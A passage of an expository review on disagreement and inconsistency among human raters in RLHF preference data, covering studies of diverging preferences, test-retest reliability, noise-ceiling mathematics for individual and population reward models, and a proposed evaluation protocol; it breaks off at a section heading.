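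Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement between raters by obtaining the individual labels for two datasets that had previously published only combined ones. In MultiPref, four raters chose between the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who trained on it used data that understated how much the raters disagreed.

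The researchers counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this measure, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three of them then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories consistently. Their agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Many pairs had more than one cause, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

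| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
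| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections" rather than raters' errors. The table supports part of this, since in most of these pairs a reasonable person could have chosen either response. The most common source of disagreement in the table seems to be how long an answer should be, which a user could choose in a setting. Aesthetic taste, the subject of Gwern's argument, comes up less often in these general-purpose prompts.

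But the researchers inferred the causes from the text. If one response is long and the other short, a rater might have been reacting to length, but this doesn't show whether that rater usually prefers short answers. Raters who interpret an ambiguous prompt differently might have the same taste. The categories are therefore good evidence that not all disagreement is carelessness, but much weaker evidence that disagreement reflects stable individual taste.

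A result from the crowdwork company Prolific shows why explanations of past choices need testing. Its researchers showed a language model a set of choices and had it explain them. They turned the explanations into features such as "cites named sources", then scored responses on those features without showing the model which response had won. Adding the features made predictions 1.4 percentage points worse. Nothing they knew about the raters predicted close calls either. They say the missing factor could be a real signal or variation within each person, and that only a test-retest study, which they have not run, could tell these apart.

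Whatever causes the disagreement, standard reward models detect it poorly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several on the two datasets and found that a small gap between two scores was not a sign that raters were divided. When they compared a diverging pair with one on which raters agreed, the models gave the diverging pair the smaller gap slightly less than half the time, which is no better than guessing. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority label did not help. One model trained on combined helpfulness scores gave an average gap of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they diverged. Training a language model on such scores would push it almost as strongly towards one side of a divided question as towards an answer everyone preferred.

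Automated evaluation has the same weakness. When the researchers asked a language model to judge MultiPref pairs, it named a winner in 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs where raters agreed. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response detected disagreement better, but the best of them ranked a diverging pair as more divisive than an agreed one only 65% of the time. Their accuracy at predicting raters' choices stayed about the same, at 66% to 68%.

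## How much disagreement is stable taste, and how much is inconsistency?

A rater who disagrees with the majority today might not disagree next month. A model of an individual rater can learn only the disagreements that recur. To measure how much of the disagreement is learnable, a researcher has to split judgements into three parts: what raters share, stable individual taste, and occasion noise, which is the variation in one rater's judgements of the same item from one occasion to the next.

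Psychologists who study beauty do this with repeated ratings. If several people rate the same items at least twice, each rating can be treated as a sum:

rating = rater's usual level + shared opinion of the item + rater's own departure from it + occasion noise

The usual level reflects that some people score everything high and others score everything low. It has no effect on a choice between two items, because it raises or lowers both equally. Call the variances of the other three terms S, T and N, for shared opinion, individual taste and noise. (Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads.) Then:

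correlation between two raters = S / (S + T + N)

correlation between one rater's first and second ratings = (S + T) / (S + T + N)

Subtracting the first correlation from the second leaves T / (S + T + N), the share that comes from stable individual taste. If everyone answers only once, the researcher can calculate only the first correlation, which includes T and N only as a sum.

With choices, too, agreement between raters can't distinguish stable taste from inconsistency. When a pair of responses splits raters 73 to 27, two raters picked at random agree 61% of the time, whether each rater has a fixed preference or has a 73% chance of choosing the first response each time. If asked again, raters with fixed preferences would repeat every answer, while raters who choose by chance would repeat only 61% of them.

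### Repeated ratings of faces and art

Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once More* that researchers had misread Cronbach's alpha when they said people largely agree about beautiful faces. Alpha measures how reliable a group's average rating is, so it rises with the size of the group. With 80 raters whose ratings correlate at only 0.10, it reaches 0.90.

He also argued that low agreement between people does not show that taste is personal. Two people's ratings of faces typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.5. If one person's ratings on two occasions also correlated at only 0.4, then the two people would share all of their stable taste, and the remaining variation in their ratings would be noise.

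Hönekopp ran three experiments with repeated ratings, using different mixes of faces and raters. He summarised the results with a "beholder index", T / (S + T), which is the proportion of stable variation that comes from private taste (T) rather than shared taste (S). The index was around one half, so private taste was about as powerful as shared taste. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports that voice preferences are also very personal, and notes that Hönekopp's results changed considerably with how varied the faces were.

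Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used the same method to compare faces with abstract paintings. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 male faces and 100 paintings on a seven-point scale, then came back a week later and did it again. Half of them rated according to their own taste. For this group, the variance divided as follows:

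| Source of variation | Paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opinion | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Stable individual taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater's usual level | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Occasion noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Effects of the session | 1.8% | 1.5% |

When we exclude each rater's usual level and the small session effects, about 67% of the variance in a rater's departures from shared opinion was stable for paintings, and 59% for faces. Some of this stability may come from people remembering their earlier scores, and a week is too short to show that a taste lasts for years.

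If we assume that all three parts follow a normal distribution, we can estimate what would have happened if the women had chosen between random pairs of paintings. Two of them would have agreed about 56% of the time, but each would have repeated about 76% of her own choices. For faces, the figures would be 67% and 79%. So people can have a lot of stable taste even when they agree barely more often than chance.

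The balance also depends on what people are asked to judge. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how masculine or feminine an unfamiliar face looked correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. By the beholder index, private taste accounts for about 9% of the stable variation in the masculinity-femininity ratings and 40% in the dominance ratings.

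*Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that the shared part of the variation was larger when raters answered yes or no than when they used a scale with several points, and larger when the faces were more diverse. Estimates from rating scales may therefore overstate how much of a simple choice is individual. The choice of AI responses probably matters too. Most of the variation will be shared if a dataset pairs good answers with broken ones, while more of it will be taste or noise if the answers are both competent and differ in tone.

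### Stable answers that are not personal taste

Leder and colleagues told the other half of their participants to ignore their own taste and rate the images as other people would. Stable individual differences still accounted for 38% of the variance in these participants' ratings of paintings, compared with 18% for shared opinion. The participants had different ideas of what other people like, and still held those ideas a week later.

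OpenAI's contractors had a similar task when they judged responses on behalf of the person who wrote the prompt. A model of one such rater might predict their choices well by learning how they imagine users, without learning what they enjoy themselves. Repeating a question separates stable answers from unstable ones, but it cannot show why an answer is stable. For example, a rater who always chose the response on the left would be perfectly consistent if the responses stayed in the same order.

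### Do raters have preferences to measure?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether raters have stable preferences before combining those preferences or personalising models to them. It draws on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that when people were asked the same political question again, their answers were often almost random. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant.

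The researchers sort raters' answers into four types and would handle each differently. Non-attitudes are answers from people who have no preference, and the researchers would exclude them or give them less weight. Constructed preferences are judgements made on the spot from whatever stands out at the time, so they would ask better questions. Measurement artifacts come from confusion, inattention or misuse of the scale, so they would fix the task or screen raters. Genuine preferences are real attitudes, though they may not be fully settled, and the researchers would train on these.

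They accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, especially those between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. They are mainly concerned about questions of values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or harmful.

If someone picks a response 75% of the time, a statistical model can treat that as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often reasonable, but they say it fails when the person has no preference, or when their answers change because of something a reward model should not learn, such as the order of the responses.

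Their test is whether a rater gives the same answer when asked again. For a choice between two responses, they suggest that a rater who repeats only about half of their answers probably has non-attitudes. But a rater would also repeat only about half of their answers on pairs they found equally good, and might still have very firm views about other pairs. If a test contained only close calls, almost anyone would appear to have no preferences.

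### Inconsistent scores in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in the existing datasets PRISM and PluriHarms. PRISM has ratings from 1 to 100, and in PluriHarms 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find similar prompts rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They chose 15 because it was roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores.

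By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM were inconsistent (20%), and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because the method matched prompts but did not require matching responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other pairs, the rater may have liked one response more than the other.

The paper's appendix also gives a very different count at the same similarity threshold, with 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) inconsistent. This may be because the larger set includes different responses to the same prompt, which PRISM participants saw side by side. Pairing the opening responses within each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations would give at most 48,066 pairs, close to the larger total. If the set does include them, many of the inconsistent pairs come from participants scoring competing responses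 differently, as the task asked them to. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs may have the same problem.

The researchers then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The scores in these cases differed by 15 to 90 points, with a mean of 35. They read each case and assigned it to one of their four types:

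| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

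These 44 cases cannot be used to estimate a test-retest rate, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They don't show how many identical responses received similar scores both times. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also say that their categories are interpretations, since they could not observe what raters were thinking.

The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, and they count this as support for their categories. But they based the classification partly on their own judgement that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so the result is close to circular.

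Some cases may come from a single occasion. The case classed as a genuine preference begins "I disagree", so it is evidently a mid-conversation reply, and few people would type exactly the same reply twice. From the second turn onwards, PRISM shows two responses from one model, and these can be identical. A participant who scored identical responses differently might have been trying to choose one, or might have assumed that they differed somewhere.

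Even a clean set of repeated ratings would not show how often a person's choices change. Someone who gives every response 20 more points on a good day still has the same favourite. But when two responses are nearly equal, a two-point shift in one score could reverse the choice. PRISM participants cannot deliberately repeat a score, because the slider does not display the number.

### Reworded prompts

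The 673 PluriHarms observations came from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful and should score higher. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps were in the direction they expected, so the 36% figure includes many differences they considered correct.

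The three reworded pairs are a better test. Raters' scores for the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, 16 to 30 points apart 12% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for ways to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

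The rate of large gaps varied by topic, from 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 22% for two about finding security flaws in an app and 24% for the reactor prompts. Across all raters, the two reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65. The wording shifted the group's ratings, so that part of the difference is neither individual taste nor random noise. Some raters may reasonably have thought that ignoring alarms sounded more dangerous than maximising power.

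On the four pairs that did differ in harm, raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 8% of observations. Some of these reversals suggest carelessness or confusion. For example, one rater gave 100 to a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and the paper says that independent checking would strengthen the result.

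The researchers also ran their own survey of 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart to reworded versions of the same content.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed?

The paper's most widely applicable claim is that leaving out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. If these changes came from removing noise, they would be a serious problem for safety training.

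This result uses another measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, the researchers divided how much the scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A high ratio counted as inconsistency.

The measure does not use repeated or equivalent questions. A theme can include an innocent question and a dangerous request, which a careful rater should score differently. Other things being equal, someone who gives 20 to the first and 90 to the second will have a higher ratio than someone who gives 80 to both. So the method may remove raters who notice differences within a theme and keep those who react to the theme itself.

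That would also help to explain why raters with below-average ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the rest, and why the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm score across all raters. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. The pattern could equally arise because raters who see some prompts on a sensitive theme as harmless have both lower averages and more varied scores.

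A simulation in the appendix drew five raters at a time and took a majority vote. The verdict differed from that of the full group on 17 prompts when only raters with low ratios were used, and on 11 when only raters with high ratios were used. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Small groups also produce different verdicts by chance, so a comparison with random groups of the same size would make the result more informative.

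Demographics, politics and psychological traits explained very little of the variation in the ratio, so a developer could not use them to screen out these raters in advance. The researchers argue that inattention does not fully explain inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks. Careless or cheating raters can certainly add to it, but the researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

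The paper gives good reasons to ask people the same question twice and shows that wording can strongly affect some harm ratings. It does not establish what share of preference data is noise.

### How often raters agree with each other

Figures for agreement between raters are much easier to find. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) reports that early RLHF work typically found agreement of 60% to 75%, citing papers from 2019 to 2023. Raters in the 2019 paper chose among four samples, so its figures are not directly comparable with agreement on pairs. In Quan's own dataset of mostly Chinese conversations, two raters agreed 74% of the time.

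Quan infers that at least 25% of such data is noise, but this assumes that every difference in taste is an error. Even then, two raters who each made independent mistakes on 15% of pairs would disagree on about a quarter of them.

Reported agreement also depends heavily on how ties are counted. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed about 63% of the time when a tie counted as an answer, and 81% when ties were left out. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time, but chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. Two people who rarely choose opposite winners can still have low agreement if one of them often declares a tie.

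Agreement between raters can still be low in newer work. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. The estimated agreement for pairs of abstract paintings is also 56%, even though each person would repeat about three quarters of their choices. The people judging arguments may have had equally stable tastes, or they may mostly have been guessing.

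### How often raters agree with themselves

True test-retest figures for choices between AI outputs seem to be rare. Ghafouri and colleagues say that in the most widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. PRISM and Community Alignment did not include planned repeats, and Prolific had not run the retest study it said was needed.

The closest thing to a retest comes from Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They took 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH data and had 33 graduate students judge them in two ways. In one task, the students chose the better response or declared no preference. In the other, which they did at a different time, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. Each pair had two raters, and the same people judged it both ways. The researchers converted the separate scores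 into choices and compared the answers:

| Answers compared | Same answer | Not opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's choice and the same rater's scores | 60% | 88% |
| Two raters' choices | 59% | 81% |
| Two raters' scores | 54% | 86% |

On exact agreement, people matched themselves across the two tasks barely more often than they matched another person on the direct choice. The change of task could have lowered their agreement with themselves, so the small gap does not necessarily mean that they have little stable individual taste. Someone who slightly prefers one response might choose it directly and then give both responses a 4. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two tasks may measure different things.

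It would be fairer to compare one rater's choices with another rater's scores, because the change of task would then affect both figures equally. The paper does not report this comparison, and its results are compatible with either a moderate amount of stable taste or very little.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used a better design, but it studied judgements of similarity rather than preference. Raters judged how similar two AI responses were, then saw some of the same pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in the opposite order. Reversing the order prevents a rater who always favours one side from appearing consistent. The paper describes the raters' answers as highly stable. But people may be much more consistent in judging whether two texts are alike than in choosing which they prefer, just as they are more consistent in judging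 a face's gender than its dominance.

Cost is probably not the main reason that preference datasets lack repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a task with 10,000 judgements, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items for each rater, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that raters cannot rely on remembering their first answer.

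## How is the noise ceiling calculated, and how would the test be run?

Suppose a developer collects those repeats and finds that raters give the same answer 80% of the time. A good model could still predict more than 80% of their choices. Test-retest agreement compares two answers, and a slip in either can make them differ, whereas a prediction only has to match one answer.

### From repeated answers to a ceiling

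Take one rater and one pair of responses, and let p be the chance that the rater picks the first response on any occasion. Assume that answers on different occasions are independent, so that p stays the same and the rater's earlier answer has no influence on the later one. The rater picks the first response both times with probability p² and the second response both times with probability (1 − p)², so

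chance of the same answer twice = p² + (1 − p)²

A model has to name one response. It does best by always naming the one the rater is more likely to pick, so

chance that the best prediction is right = the larger of p and 1 − p

Test-retest agreement, A, is the average chance that a rater repeats an answer, over all the raters and pairs in the test. The noise ceiling for individual models, C, is the average accuracy of the best predictions. If p is 0.9 for every rater and pair, A is 82% (0.81 + 0.01), but a model can reach 90%, which is C, by always predicting the first response. So A is a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit.

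A model that imitated this rater perfectly, picking the first response with 90% probability, would match the rater's next answer only 82% of the time. A good predictor can therefore score higher than a perfect copy of the rater. For a similar reason, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses two ceilings for average ratings, a lower one for a model that does as well as a typical rater and a higher one for an ideal model with no rater noise.

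Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, list many papers and lectures that treat agreement between two annotators as the limit for a model, although an earlier review had found 20 systems that exceeded it. The researchers simulated two annotators who labelled items using the same probabilities, which is equivalent to one annotator labelling everything twice. A model trained on 1,000 of the labels had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored only 0.58 against each other. In other simulations, the researchers hid a variable that influenced the annotators, and when that variable mattered enough, the model scored below the annotators' agreement.

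### How far above A can the ceiling be?

A does not determine C exactly, because raters are surer about some pairs than others. Let d be the difference between p and 1 − p, ignoring its sign. It is 0 if the rater is tossing a coin and 1 if the rater always gives the same answer. The two formulas then become

A = (1 + average of d²) / 2

C = (1 + average of d) / 2

Since d is never more than 1, d² is never more than d, so C cannot be lower than A. The average of a set of squares is also never less than the square of the average. The average of d therefore cannot exceed the square root of the average of d², which is √(2A − 1). Together these give

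A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If A is 80%, C is between 80% and 88.7%. It is 80% if the raters are certain about 60% of pairs and choose at random on the other 40%. It is 88.7% if they are equally sure about every pair and pick their favourite 88.7% of the time.

Real raters are probably somewhere in between. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small retest in which ten people judged pairs of AI responses again after three days. They preferred the same response for 74% of the pairs on which they had originally had a strong preference, but for only 59% of those on which it had been slight. So p does seem to vary from pair to pair. We can get a rough middle estimate by assuming, as for the face and painting ratings earlier, that shared opinion, individual taste and occasion noise all follow normal distributions:

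| Test-retest agreement (A) | Lowest possible ceiling | Ceiling if all parts are normal | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 72.4% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 94.7% |

The same mathematics appears in an early machine learning result. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) studied a rule that labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data, the copied label is like a second answer to the same question, so the rule's accuracy corresponds to A and the best possible accuracy to C. If R is the lowest possible error rate, the rule's error rate is at most 2R(1 − R), which rearranges to the upper bound above. The original proof needed some conditions on the data, but *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981)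 showed that the inequality holds without them.

Vision researchers already use both bounds. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, asked people which of two brief displays contained a faint pattern. In some blocks of 100 trials, the last 50 repeated the first 50 in a different order. Neri used how often each person gave the same answer both times to calculate bounds on how well the best possible model would predict their answers, and found that a simple model of their vision fell within those bounds.

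With more than two options, A is still the lower bound, but the upper bound rises slightly. For a choice among four responses, as in Community Alignment, an A of 80% allows a ceiling of up to 89.2%. For numerical ratings, the highest correlation a model can have with one set of ratings is the square root of the retest correlation, so a retest correlation of 0.64 would give a ceiling of 0.8. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applied the same rule to average ratings of images.

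### The ceiling for a population model

The derivation also works for two different raters. For each pair of responses, let q be the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks the first. Two such raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and between-rater agreement, B, is the average of this over all response pairs. The best population model's accuracy on a response pair is the larger of q and 1 − q, so the population ceiling lies between B and (1 + √(2B − 1)) / 2.

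For OpenAI's training raters, whose B was 72.6%, the population ceiling is therefore between 72.6% and 83.6%. The company's reward models scored 72.4%, so they may have been as much as 11 points below the best possible single score.

Now suppose that A is 80% and B is 65% on the same pairs. The ceiling is between 80% and 88.7% for individual models, and between 65% and 77.4% for population models. These ranges do not overlap, so the best individual model must beat the best population model by at least 2.6 points.

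The gain would be that small if, on every pair, 57.4% of raters always picked one response, 2.6% always picked the other, and 40% chose at random. Knowing who the rater was would improve predictions only for the 2.6%. But the same A and B allow a gain of about 23 points. Suppose everyone always agrees on 30% of pairs. On the rest, half the raters prefer one response and half prefer the other, and each rater picks their preferred response 83% of the time. A population model could then predict 65% of choices, and an individual model 88%.

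If we again assume normal distributions, the ceilings are about 74% for population models and 86% for individual ones, a gain of 12 points. The same calculation for the women in Vienna who rated faces and paintings gives 75% and 85% for choices between faces, and 64% and 83% for choices between paintings. So modelling individual taste could improve predictions nearly twice as much for abstract art as for faces.

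A can be higher than B even when individual models cannot be more accurate. Suppose half the raters always pick the first response and the other half pick it 60% of the time. A is 76% and B is 68%, so the raters have stable differences. But the best prediction is the first response for everyone, so both ceilings are 80%. Knowing the rater would still improve the predicted probabilities, reducing the average loss from 0.50 to 0.34, but a test that reports only accuracy would not show this improvement.

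Having more than three raters judge each pair would narrow the range for the population ceiling. A third rater adds nothing, because the chance that three raters all agree is 1 − 3q(1 − q), which depends on the same quantity as B. With ten raters, the share of unanimous verdicts can distinguish between cases that have the same B. For example, B is 65% if every pair splits raters 77 to 23, and also if raters always agree on 30% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Ten raters would be unanimous on about 8% of pairs in the first case and 30% in the second. In principle, asking one rater the same question many times would narrow the individual range in the same way, but people would soon start to remember their answers.

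### When the calculation fails

Memory makes A too high. Suppose raters would repeat 70% of their answers if they judged each pair afresh, but they remember one answer in three and give it again. The measured A is then 80%, which implies a ceiling of at least 80%, but the real ceiling could be as low as 70%. If B is 65%, a gain over a population model is no longer guaranteed.

Changes in taste make A too low. Suppose raters are certain about every pair, but their preferences reverse on 20% of pairs between the two sessions. A is again 80%, yet a model of their current tastes could predict every choice, exceeding the supposed limit of 88.7%. Comparing a short delay with a long one would show whether agreement falls over time, but fading memory and changing taste would both make it fall.

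Changes between sessions also affect how a model should be scored. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had language models predict people's survey answers, then gave the same people the survey again two weeks later. Simulations that used an interview and other survey answers from the first round were right 72.8% of the time on first-round answers and 70.7% on second-round ones. Accuracy barely changed for simulations that used only demographic facts (60.4% and 60.3%). The richer simulations may have picked up something about how people felt or answered at the time, which would not help predict a later choice.

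Both ceilings also depend on who takes part and what they judge. B describes a wider population only if the raters are a random sample of it. A and B should come from the same pairs of responses, because raters agree more with themselves and each other when one response is obviously better.

Measuring how often each rater sides with the majority, instead of using the formula, is misleading when there are few raters per pair. Suppose five raters judge each pair and the true split is always 70 to 30, so the population ceiling is 70%. The majority of all five matches a rater's answer about 75% of the time, because that rater's own vote helped to decide it. The majority of the other four matches only about 61% of the time, because four votes often give the wrong winner or a tie. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) reports both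 kinds of figure, as upper and lower bounds on the ceiling. More raters would bring the two closer together. B avoids this problem because the share of pairs of raters who agree is correct on average, even with few raters.

If the ceiling is set too low, a model appears to have less room to improve than it really has. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examined four common ways of estimating the ceiling for models that predict brain recordings and found that they underestimate it in different settings.

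A well-designed model may also fall short of a correct ceiling. C is the accuracy of a predictor that knows p for every rater and pair, but a real model has to infer a rater's preferences from choices about other pairs. For example, a rater might always prefer one poem because it mentions the town where they grew up. That preference is stable and counts towards C, but no model could learn it from the rater's other choices unless the town came up in those too.

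Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, makes a related distinction between reactions that share a common structure and reactions that are specific to one item. A model can use common structure, such as a person's general liking for short answers, to predict their choices on new items. It can predict an item-specific reaction only after seeing that person judge that very item. The gap between C and a model's accuracy is therefore partly the model's failure and partly taste that does not generalise, and the size of the gap does not show how much comes from each.

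### Normalised accuracy

Some researchers summarise this kind of test in one number:

normalised accuracy = model accuracy / A

If a model predicts 72% of choices and raters repeat 80% of theirs, its normalised accuracy is 72/80, or 90%. Park and colleagues preregistered this measure for their study. In their version, 1.0 means that a simulation predicts a person's answers as accurately as the person repeats them two weeks later.

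Since C can be higher than A, normalised accuracy can exceed 100%. The best model of a rater whose p is always 0.9 would score 110% (90/82). For choices between two responses, the bounds on C limit normalised accuracy to about 121%, which is possible only when A is about 59%. A higher result must come from sampling error or a broken assumption, such as tastes that changed between sessions. Other noise-corrected measures have the same property. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) warns that its measure of how similarly two systems make decisions can exceed 1 when internal noise is high.

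A more misleading feature of normalised accuracy is that it does not start at zero. Tossing a coin predicts half of all choices, so its normalised accuracy is 56% if A is 90%, but 83% if A is 60%. A useless model therefore looks better when the raters are less consistent. A population model may also have a high score. If it predicts 70% of choices and an individual model predicts 75%, with A at 80%, their normalised accuracies are 88% and 94%. Both look close to perfect, but the individual model has covered only half the distance from the population model to A.

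For clarity, Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy next to people's own consistency in their main text and put the normalised figures in a supplementary table. This makes it easier to see whether a high ratio of accuracy to consistency came from an accurate model or inconsistent people.

The noise ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for simulating survey respondents, reports a test-retest accuracy of 81.7%, but gives partial credit on numerical questions. Someone who answered 60 and later 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 would count as 90% consistent. A figure like this can serve as the denominator for a model scored the same way, but the bounds on C do not apply to it.

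### A protocol for the test

Vision research has a precedent for the whole procedure. In *Modeling second-order boundary perception*, five people judged 4,000 images each. The researchers set aside 1,000 images that the participants judged twice, and trained a model of each person on the other 3,000. They then compared how often the model's judgements matched the person's with how often the person's own two judgements matched. The median difference was between about one and five percentage points for the models they tested. The researchers treated self-agreement as an upper bound, but a model that matched it might still have had room to improve.

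For AI responses, the researchers would generate a fixed set of pairs so that different raters judge the same text. They would ask raters to follow their own taste and require a choice on every pair, since ties would complicate both A and B. Each rater would judge some pairs for training and others for testing. At least ten raters would judge each test pair.

The raters would judge the test pairs again after a delay. The gap of 20 items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend may be too short, because people can remember a striking poem or a bad answer for much longer. A separate session one or two weeks later would be safer and closer to the real task of predicting what someone will want in future. The repeats should look like any other pair, so that raters do not try to be consistent.

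The researchers would also swap the left and right responses on some repeats to catch raters who favour one side. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter, reliability statistics alone cannot reveal this kind of systematic bias.

Swapping the order on every repeat could make the ceiling too low. Suppose someone picks response X every time it is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. Across both positions they pick it 80% of the time, so a model that ignores position could be right 80% of the time. Their agreement with themselves would be 60% on swapped repeats, giving a ceiling of only 72.4%. On repeats in the original order, it would average 76%. Swapping a random half gives an average of 68%, which is the value the formula assumes for someone who picks X 80% of the time. The researchers should also report the swapped and unswapped figures separately, because a large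 difference between them suggests position bias.

Both judgements of a test pair must stay out of training. If one is in the training data, a model can memorise it and score close to A without learning anything about the rater's taste. The same problem arises when reworded versions of a prompt, pairs that share a response, or pairs from one conversation turn are split between the training and test data. Park and colleagues screened for this kind of overlap by having a language model compare 54,694 combinations of survey and interview questions. After checking its results by hand, they identified 24 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview.

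The researchers would then use three models to predict each rater's choices in the second session:

- a population model trained on everyone's training choices
- the rater's own model, which could start from the population scores and add personal adjustments learned from that rater's training choices
- another rater's model, which has the same design and the same amount of personal data but uses someone else's adjustments

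The other rater's model is a control. An individual model might predict better than the population model only because its design suits the data better, or because Bradley-Terry ranked some responses poorly, as in the 60–40 example earlier. Another rater's model would share those advantages. If it predicts a rater's choices as well as the rater's own model does, the improvement does not come from capturing that person's taste. The researchers would average the results over many other raters so that the comparison does not depend on one unusual match.

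| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Own model beats both of the others | It learned individual taste that the single score misses |
| Own model beats the other rater's but not the population model | It learned some individual taste, but the personal adjustments also added errors, perhaps from too little data |
| Own model and the other rater's both beat the population model by the same amount | The improvement comes from the design of the model |
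| All three do equally well | The models found no individual taste that improves accuracy on new pairs |

The raters' own answers can also be used to predict the same choices. Copying the rater's answer from the first session gives an accuracy of A, and copying another rater's answer gives roughly B. These accuracies can be compared directly with the models' because all are measured on the same answers to the same pairs.

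Raters may still have individual taste even if the result matches the last row of the table, where A is well above B but the rater's own model does no better than the population model. The rater's model may have had too few training choices, or the taste may not carry over from one pair to another. Training on 25, 50 and 100 choices per rater would help to separate these explanations, because accuracy should keep rising if the problem is too little data.

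### How many judgements are enough?

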